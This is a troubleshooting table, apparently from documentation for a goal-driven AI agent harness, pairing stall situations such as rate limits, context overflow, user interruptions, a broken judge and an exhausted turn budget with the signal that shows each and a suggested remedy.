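| The agent is busy but makes no progress | Files, check results or the best measurement stop changing | Change the approach or the goal; more turns alone probably won't help |
| Background work is still running | A live process or a delay | Wait without using turns, and inspect any job that takes much longer than usual |
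| The service is overloaded or the connection drops | The error type | Retry a few times with increasing delays, then pause |
| A rate or usage limit applies | The error type and reset time | Wait for the reset; continue automatically only if the user has agreed |
| The login, credit or model is missing | The error type | Fix the account or settings, then resume the goal or set it again |
| The conversation no longer fits | An overflow after summarising | Start a new session with the goal and a short summary of the work |
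| The user interrupted the agent | The interruption itself | Stay paused until the user resumes |
| Somebody reopened an old session | An active goal in the saved state | Show the goal, check what has changed and ask before continuing |
| The agent can't proceed | A "blocked" verdict | Supply the missing input or rewrite the goal |
| The judge is broken | Unreadable verdicts or failed calls | Repair the judge; the work itself may be fine |
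| An executed check keeps failing | No retries left | Find out whether the fault is in the check or the work |
| The budget has run out | The counter | Review the work before allowing more turns |
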